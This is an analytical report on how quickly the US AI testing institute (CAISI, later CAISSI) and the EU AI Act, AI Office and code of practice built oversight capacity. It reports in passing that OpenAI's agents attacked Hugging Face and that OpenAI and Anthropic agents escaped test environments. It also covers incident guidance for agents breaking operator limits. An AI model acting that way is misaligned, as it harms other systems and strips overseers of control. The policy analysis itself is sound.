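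Unpublished testing of American models seems to have continued. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) cites two people familiar with the institute who said it was continuing frontier testing and research as before. The institute also still had highly regarded technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. The first renaming changed what outsiders could learn from the institute but left it able to test models.

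The institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, took 20 months to produce its first result. The two agreed to develop evaluations together in February 2025, and the first, a chemistry test called DualChem, appeared in late October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and the developers kept them private so that no model could learn the answers in training.

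Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the test. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially serving a harmful purpose. The benchmark gives the government a serious new tool, but the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles several times in 20 months. An institution that began designing its tests only after a rapid transition had started could finish them too late.

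### The losses of 2026

The institute lost two directors, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, in just over three months. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House had him removed after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's account that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him later that month.

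On 20 July the department confirmed that Fall was leaving too. An official said his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. On 8 November, more than three and a half months later, the institute still had no permanent head. The government had filled the post in three months when the institute was new and in about a week after removing Burns, but neither interval is a good guide to how long the institute takes to find a head who stays.

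Its public work suffered at the same time. In May the institute announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, then took the announcement down. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials ordered the removal while they finished a new executive order. It is unclear whether the agreements lapsed. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

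About a week later, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. OpenAI had argued to administration officials that the institute should keep its power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, worried more that heavy testing by anyone would slow innovation.

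The halt was only partial. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, after the reported instruction, and the institute had published an assessment of it by the time Fall left in July, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST also lists later work on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a joint exercise with the UK institute. Yet AP reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Officials most likely allowed it to publish on Chinese models but withheld most of what it learned about American ones, though no official has said so. AP also reports that Congress began asking in August why the safety reports had stopped.

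The institute also continued to issue guidance. In October it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, in issuing NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions and break the limits their operators set. The practices cover preparation, detection, shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before restarting, and telling the government and the public.

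The AI Action Plan had asked for work on incident response 15 months earlier, but in May 2026 Raunak and Cihon were still "sketching the problem space", as their subtitle put it. In July, news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The finished practices followed within three months. The incident probably sped them up, though the preparatory work must have helped.

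The institute had less influence over decisions. In June the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The restrictions lasted almost three weeks, until Lutnick announced that the company had dealt with the government's concerns. The Commerce Department, the institute's parent, made the legal decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president, in which the institute played only a minor part. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities.

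This episode complicates any estimate based on the institute alone. The US government used binding power over a frontier developer very quickly because it already had export controls and did not need a new AI regulator. But it lacked a reliable way to base the decision on technical evidence. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, calling its approach to restricting models "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asking for a framework set in law. That same week, Axios reported that the White House had completed its voluntary testing framework on time, but the administration had not said what was in it or when companies would start using it.

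In a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, technology executives agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to prevent their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked AP what role government testing would have if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators. A company can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using its evaluations, so such auditors would not obviously be more secure than the institute.

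### A closer place in government

By 12 October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" the month before. That day CNA carried a report by The Information of a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, which mattered more than the new name. The officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the institute. In November two former officials told AP anonymously that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

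The administration has a reasonable case for this. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Events in the spring and summer support that view. The institute had little say in the restrictions on Anthropic, and in July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of cyber vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part. Some supporters also hope that the institute will get more money if it is closer to the president. The British example is somewhat encouraging. Jade Leung of the UK institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges that her institute has more influence across government than the American one.

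Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the president or the technology industry. In October Trump set up a new Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP in response that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. His worry applies equally to the institute. Cairncross, one of the two men its senior staff would report to, had told it to stop publishing, and his office reportedly asked American companies to hold back models from British testers.

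Both sides could be right, since an institute can gain influence inside government while losing the freedom to contradict it in public. The evidence so far favours the critics. The White House had already removed a director over his past employer and restricted the institute's reports before it drew the staff closer, and the extra money has not arrived. According to AP, the budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. According to Transformer, the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. If it had about 100 employees, the American one had no more than about 33. However, the reporting change was only weeks old in November, and Congress decides the budget, so it is too early to say that the move has failed to bring resources.

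The effect on publication matters more to anyone outside the US government. A president who trusts the institute's private briefings may act on them faster than on a published report. But another country deciding whether to limit its own AI development based on American findings would need to see them, and would want some assurance that the White House had not edited them.

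## The EU AI Act: from proposal to first enforcement

The EU's AI Office can force a developer to hand over a model, which neither the British nor the American institute can do, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to first using these powers, about five times as long as either institute took to publish its first evaluation.

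### Five years in stages

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, reached a political agreement on a common text in December 2023. Legal checks, translation and formal votes followed. According to *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, the Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, though none of its requirements applied yet.

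The Act set the dates for the steps that followed. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, started in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The table below gives the lags to the nearest half month.

| Stage | Date | From the proposal | From the previous stage | How the EU used the time |
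|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 | – | – |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 31.5 | 31.5 | Negotiation |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 39.5 | 8 | Legal checks, translation, votes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51.5 | 12 | Preparation allowed by the Act |
| Powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63.5 | 12 | Preparation allowed by the Act |
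| First requests for information | probably 24 August 2026 | 64 | 0.5 | Enforcement |

Negotiation and formal adoption took 39.5 months, and the Act then allowed 24 months for preparation. The Commission first used its powers under the Act about three weeks after gaining them.

Lawmakers can shorten the preparation period by writing earlier dates into the law, but the Commission may not have been able to get ready any sooner. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it must conduct proceedings under the Act, dates from 20 July 2026, 13 days before the powers began. The panel of scientists that advises the AI Office had only just held its first meeting. This timing may partly reflect officials' tendency to use all the time they have. But if the powers had started in 2025, the Commission would have had to do much of this work far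 faster or begin without it.

The 64-month figure overstates how long the rules for general-purpose AI took, because the April 2021 proposal did not contain any. The Council included a first version in its negotiating position of December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Parliament voted for more detailed duties in June 2023. The first requests for information came 44.5 months after the Council's version and 38.5 months after the Parliament's. Negotiators settled this part of the law in six to twelve months, compared with 31.5 for the Act as a whole.

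This shorter timeline is the fairer measure of how quickly the EU can regulate a new technology, but the EU was lucky that a bill on AI was already halfway through the legislature when ChatGPT appeared. The bill had a legal basis, a system of penalties and negotiators who knew the subject. A government starting from nothing would have to do that earlier work too. The EU is better placed now than in 2021 because it can amend an existing law.

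Kennedys notes that providers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance any models they put on the market before August 2025. The extra time probably matters little for frontier models, because developers replace them so quickly.

### Turning the Act into capacity

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and treats general-purpose models separately. All providers of these models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The separate "high-risk" category includes AI used for purposes such as recruitment, and AI safety components in products like toys and medical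 devices.

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities do most of the enforcement for AI systems, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Each country needs a market surveillance authority, which can check systems already on sale and impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. The EU therefore needed at least two authorities in each of 27 countries to supervise high-risk systems, compared with one office for general-purpose models.

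The AI Office was the quickest part to set up. The Act's definition of the office refers to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024, six months before the Act entered into force. The Commission could act before the law was in force because the office is legally a function of the Commission, just as the US institute is part of NIST, and could begin with the Commission's existing staff and budget. The office first used its binding power about 31 months after that decision, but it had held that power for only three weeks.

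The office also has a scientific panel to advise it and the national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (30 July 2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and had "recently" met for the first time. The meeting came almost two years after the Act entered into force and a year after the duties for general-purpose models began. The Commission also announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the office's lead scientific adviser, a role that includes testing and evaluating models.

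High-risk systems also need harmonised standards, which are detailed technical standards that private European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards specify what tests to run and what records to keep to meet the Act's duties, such as managing risks or keeping a system accurate. If a company follows them, authorities presume that it has met the corresponding legal duty unless they find otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to prove that their own method is good enough.

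The next table compares the planned dates with what happened.

| Step | Planned date | What happened | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Began on time | 0 |
| Powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Began on time | 0 |
| National contact points named | 2 August 2025 | 8 of 27 listed by March 2026 | At least 7 for the other 19 |
| Harmonised standards | April 2025 | Not ready in November 2025 | At least 6.5 |
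| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Still in draft on 30 July 2026 | At least 6 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | 16 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | 12 |

The two steps that the EU completed on time both concern general-purpose models. Neither depended on national governments, and a voluntary code of practice filled the role that harmonised standards were meant to play for high-risk systems. The steps that required action by 27 governments or outside committees were late. Central control doesn't fully explain the difference, however, because the guidelines on high-risk systems were also late, and the Commission itself was responsible for them.

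The count of contact points is an imperfect measure of national readiness. One country might have chosen its authority without completing the formalities, and another might have named an authority with no staff. The Commission was still reminding governments to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources when its powers began in August 2026.

### The Omnibus: eight months to agree a delay

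By late 2025, companies' high-risk duties under the Act were nine months away, but most of the standards and many of the supervisors for them were missing. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amendments were in force by 27 July, less than a week before the duties were due to start.

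Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission first proposed that the new start date depend on when standards and the bodies that assess compliance were ready, and be no later than December 2027. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which let companies plan but will cause the same problem again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

The main argument for the delay was that a company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what its national authority would accept, and in some countries might not have known which authority to ask. It could have spent heavily on a compliance system and then had to rebuild it when the standards came out, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Another worry was uneven enforcement, because the same product could have faced a strict inspector in one country and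 none in the next.

Industry also wanted a delay for broader reasons. Whelan reports in *EU to simplify AI Act amid pressure from tech giants* that the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before key duties began. American technology companies and the Trump administration argued that the Act would stifle innovation. According to CADE Project's *Virkkunen’s AI Act simplification initiative*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the EU's digital rules overlapped and that Europe had to cut red tape for its companies, especially in AI.

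However, the delay left people without the Act's protection for another 16 months, for example when an employer used AI to reject them for a job. It also penalised companies that had prepared on time, since they had paid for compliance that their competitors could now postpone. And it may have weakened every later deadline, because industry experts do much of the standards writing, and their employers have little reason to hurry if late standards lead to late duties. The Commission could instead have written its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are missing, though that would also have taken time and expertise.

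By late 2025, some delay was probably the better choice, because enforcing detailed duties without standards or supervisors would have produced a lot of paperwork but little safety. Critics have a stronger case about the preceding years. The Act gave governments a year from its entry into force to name their authorities, which is easy compared with hiring inspectors, yet most had still not registered a contact point seven months after the deadline.

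The delay makes the high-risk rules one of the slowest parts of the record. If the new dates hold, the first high-risk duties will apply 79.5 months after the Commission's proposal, and those for systems built into regulated products will apply after 87.5 months. The general-purpose rules entered the negotiations later but took effect more than two years before the first high-risk duties are due.

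The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate much faster than it did in 2021–24. It took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39.5 for the original Act. But it was narrower, most large companies wanted it, and everyone involved faced a 2 August deadline. A proposal to give the Commission stronger powers over frontier developers would face more opposition, so eight months is probably close to the best case for an amendment.

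The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, just under seven months after the political agreement. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the guidelines on the ban were still in draft that day, with comments open until January. The Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta questions about "nudification" apps on the same day, but under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

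The amendments also gave the AI Office more work. The Council of the EU's summary of the proposal lists central oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The office now supervises such systems when the same company provides both the system and the model. This reduces the EU's dependence on slow national authorities but spreads the office's small staff over more cases.

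### The AI Office's staff

According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. They work in six units, several of which promote AI in areas such as robotics, health and public services. Far fewer people supervise frontier developers. Just before the Act's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 people.

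Virkkunen gave higher figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. She counted more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). The two sets of figures may cover different dates or include different kinds of contract. On either count, the unit is less than half the size of the UK institute, which had roughly 100 employees in 2026 and has no laws to enforce.

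Most outside observers think this is too few. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the news agency AFP that the office had nowhere near enough staff to match the risks. He also wanted guarantees of its operational independence, which it lacks as part of the Commission. According to a European Commission account of its work on AI agents, the Commission has called for tenders for outside technical assistance, part of which covers testing the agents' safety and security.

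The AI Office was also still building its own test environment almost 32 months after its founding decision. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise, reported in mid-September that the Commission was working on secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. By comparison, the UK institute had reported running pre-deployment tests nine and a half months after its announcement.

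### Waiting for Mythos

The UK institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model within a week of its announcement in April 2026, but the EU took months to test the model after US export control orders, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The report gives no dates, so we can say only that the EU's lag was at least two months.

It is unclear how much of the delay came from Washington. The American restrictions on foreign access that became public in June lasted almost three weeks, too short to explain a delay of several months. The EU also had no right to access the model when Anthropic announced it. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered access to one EU agency, the cyber security agency ENISA, which would still have had to test the model. Virkkunen pointed out that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, in August.

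Britain got the model sooner than the EU, although it had no legal power to demand it. Its institute had worked with Anthropic for more than two years, and the company knew how its testers would use a model. In the spring of 2026 the AI Office had neither that relationship nor the power to demand access. It now has the power, but an EU official told AFP that the same problem could arise again. An EU order, like a British statute, would not oblige the US government to permit the export.

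The EU has more bargaining strength than Britain because it is a much larger market. A company that wanted to avoid its demands would have to give up customers in 27 countries. But the official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. The Commission has taken that risk under other laws. In July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

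### A year of duties without enforcement

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the European Commission could not enforce. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents this year as productive. The AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and most developers of the most advanced models signed the code of practice. The Commission described the dialogues as its tool of first choice and planned to continue them after August 2026.

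But an official from the office was less satisfied in March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* for the regulatory news service MLex. Some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data. When the Commission gained its powers, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not taken part in the dialogues and were a year overdue in publishing the summary, which is one of the simplest duties in the Act.

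So the year of preparation secured cooperation mostly from companies that were already willing. People designing a faster institution may see duties without penalties as a way to start early, and such duties probably do help the regulator learn and the more careful companies prepare.

### The first requests for information

Sources disagree about when the Commission first used its powers. A lawyer's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives 29 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, has probably seen the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend, which AFP quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using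 new AI powers* (2026). The five-day difference hardly affects the lags.

The Commission asked about two subjects. The copyright requests went to the companies that had not published their training summaries. The security requests went to developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays the news site Euractiv, describes what the Commission wanted to know:

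- how the developers protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to supply documentation and any further information needed to check compliance, according to the Mondaq article. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

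If the provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall it. No other body covered here has comparable powers over frontier models under a law written for AI.

Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which casts some doubt on how binding they were. When the AI Office asks about AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, a "simple" request creates no duty to reply, and fines apply only to false or misleading answers. For general-purpose models, the Mondaq article treats every request under Article 91 as binding, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, also reports that the Commission can fine a provider for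 refusal alone. On balance, the August requests count as the first use of binding power. A stricter test would require proof that a company complied, which came by 9 November, when Virkkunen announced that all the companies had replied.

She gave this news to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon and added that on 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI had acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, more than three months earlier.

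The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen admitted that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Benifei had complained in the summer that the EU found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

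By early December the Commission had announced no investigation, corrective measure or fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In November Virkkunen still said the Commission could open investigations, and added that several American states had opened theirs. Some press coverage in October, following Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had described the AI Office as already investigating the two companies, which was premature if it meant a formal investigation.

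More than 34 months after its founding decision, the AI Office had therefore still not reached working capacity, if that means having made decisions about companies. This judgment is a little harsh, since its staff were reading developers' answers and the dialogues may have changed how some companies work. But outsiders can't check, because the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to give AFP any details of what the companies had handed over.

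The Act's reach is also uncertain. Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier rejects this and says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Nobody will know which reading is correct until the Commission makes a decision and a company challenges it in court, which could take years.

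The answer would matter a great deal in a rapid AI transition, because a developer might use its strongest model internally for months, to write code or to help build the next model, before selling it. If the members of the Parliament are right, the AI Office could have no power over that model until it reached the European market. If Regnier is right, the office could act sooner, but only after the developer had lost control of the model and somebody had told the Commission.

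## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: drafting against a deadline

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify how. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief from the think tank interface, that lawmakers used broad terms such as "state of the art" so that the rules would not go out of date, but that companies then needed more concrete guidance. Technical standards usually provide this guidance, but they would not have been ready by August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to guide companies in the meantime, and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for finishing it.

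Signing the code has practical benefits, although following it isn't conclusive proof that a provider complies with the Act. The European Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Signatories can withdraw at any time.

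The code has three chapters, and a provider can choose which to sign. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for providers whose models pose systemic risk. The drafters expected there to be between 5 and 15 such companies at any time.

### Forty-nine weeks of drafting

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other industries, universities and civil society attended the online opening meeting two months later, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission later put the total at more than 1,400 participants.

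The EU, like Britain, got started quickly by bringing in people who already knew the field. Thirteen independent experts, who could not have financial interests in the outcome, wrote the code. The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures against risk, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the technical group. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British government when it set up its taskforce.

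| Step | Date | Weeks since the previous step | Weeks since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for participants | 30 July 2024 | – | 0 |
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 | 9 | 9 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 6 | 15 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 5 | 20 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 12 | 32 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 17 | 49 |

The delays grew as drafting went on. The first draft came out about a week later than the AI Office had planned. The third was three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code came ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

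Part of the reason was the amount of feedback. In Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs count 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission gave participants until 15 January to comment and promised the next draft for the week of 17 February. That left thirteen people about five weeks to read hundreds of submissions, meet with each working group and rewrite the text, which ended up taking them eight weeks.

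The final round took more than twice as long as planned, and politics probably explains more of that delay. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attribute it partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They write that the experts and the AI Office spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns. Neither author is neutral. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, and Caroli used to advise Benifei in the European Parliament. But their account fits the timetable, because the drafters had a complete text to revise by the final round.

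### What the deadline did

The experts missed the 2 May deadline without consequence, but missing 2 August would have left companies with legal duties and no agreed guidance on them. The experts finished 23 days before that date. The AI Office had also said at the start that the European Commission would write common rules itself if the code was inadequate. This probably helped, since companies that disliked the draft couldn't count on avoiding rules by holding out.

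The copyright chapter settled a question that the drafters might have put off without a deadline. Rights-holders wanted strict technical limits on the use of their work in training, while AI companies wanted more freedom. Much of the argument was about robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated programs to leave alone. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that rights-holders considered the file too crude but had not agreed on a replacement. The final code requires signatories to obey robots.txt and to identify and comply with other suitable machine-readable signals. The compromise is workable, and more months of talks might not have produced a better one while rights-holders disagreed among themselves.

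The late finish left companies little time to sign and comply. The Commission asked them to sign before 1 August, three weeks after publication, but it and the AI Board, which represents national governments, didn't confirm that the code was adequate until that day. The Commission accepted that nobody could put the whole safety chapter into practice in that time, and mentioned the cyber security measures in particular. It said that for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission first offered this grace period to companies in private meetings and admitted it only after press reports.

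The code took 49 weeks to write, but two years passed between the call for participants and the date the Commission could start fining anyone for breaching the duties the code explains. A government that needed a similar code in an emergency could shorten the second year more easily than the first, because the Act set the enforcement date. But companies would still need some months to hire staff and secure their systems.

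### Did speed cost substance?

Outside testing became one of the main disputes over the safety chapter. The first draft, as quoted by the AI news site The Decoder, would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable outside evaluators. The third draft kept an independent assessment before release but exempted models that companies could show were safe enough. Companies would also have to help outsiders study the model after release.

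Readers disagreed about whether the third draft weakened the rules on outside evaluation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal summary, describes the draft as narrowing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed it for making it harder than in the second draft for companies to exempt themselves. Industry groups called outside evaluations "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Opponents also argued that qualified evaluators were scarce, that there was no settled way to judge the quality of their tests, and that the Act did not require outside evaluation.

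The final version requires outside evaluation only in some circumstances. One way for a company to avoid it is to show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, this comparison has three parts:

- The new model must not create any materially different way for the risk to come about.
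- It must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model can be one that was on the market before the chapter came out, even if no outsider tested it, provided the company knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is generous to older models, but a company releasing a model clearly more capable than its previous ones should still fail the benchmark condition. The drafters therefore weakened the rule but kept it for the cases where outside testing matters most. The AI Office could have done little of the testing anyway, because it still lacked a finished test environment.

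The list of risks had a less straightforward history. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the third draft covered a narrower range of risks than the first. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group CDT, objected that the draft made privacy risks optional and dropped environmental risks, although the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted both as systemic. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the same draft, Hugging Face instead criticised the inclusion of two categories of systemic risk that it found especially problematic.

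The final chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the experts restored environmental risks as an example to consider, alongside privacy, discrimination and many more. However, each company decides whether any of these other risks is a systemic risk of its model.

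Protection for whistleblowers got weaker during drafting. The third draft would have committed signatories not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks, but the final chapter has no separate commitment of this kind. Soder and Prović conclude that workers must rely on the existing EU directive on whistleblowers, which probably doesn't protect employees in the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The chapter mentions the directive in connection with a measure on "healthy risk culture", so companies may still have a softer duty. In August 2026 the Commission opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, according to 高. Employees in the United States can use it, but with less protection against retaliation than the third draft would have given them.

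Haste does not explain these changes well. The whistleblower commitment disappeared during the longest round of drafting, when the experts were taking extra time and companies were lobbying hard. A slower process might have weakened the chapter further by giving opponents more time to organise.

Another drawback of working quickly was probably that the experts built mainly on what leading companies already did. According to Caroli and Uuk, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, acknowledged in early 2025 that the code largely matched industry best practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this would make it a useful tool for compliance but not a way of "robustly raising the bar". Even so, the code ties similar practices to a law with penalties, whereas a company can drop its own safety policy whenever it likes. For a body that has to start work quickly, writing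 down existing good practice seems a sensible first step, as long as it can tighten the rules later.

### Who pressed for what

Developers disagreed about the code. Marcelin and Apraxine report that some large technology companies accused the drafters of going beyond the Act, while others welcomed the final changes as improvements. On 30 June 2025, 33 European founders and investors called the code incomplete and complained that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". In their letter three days later, European chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

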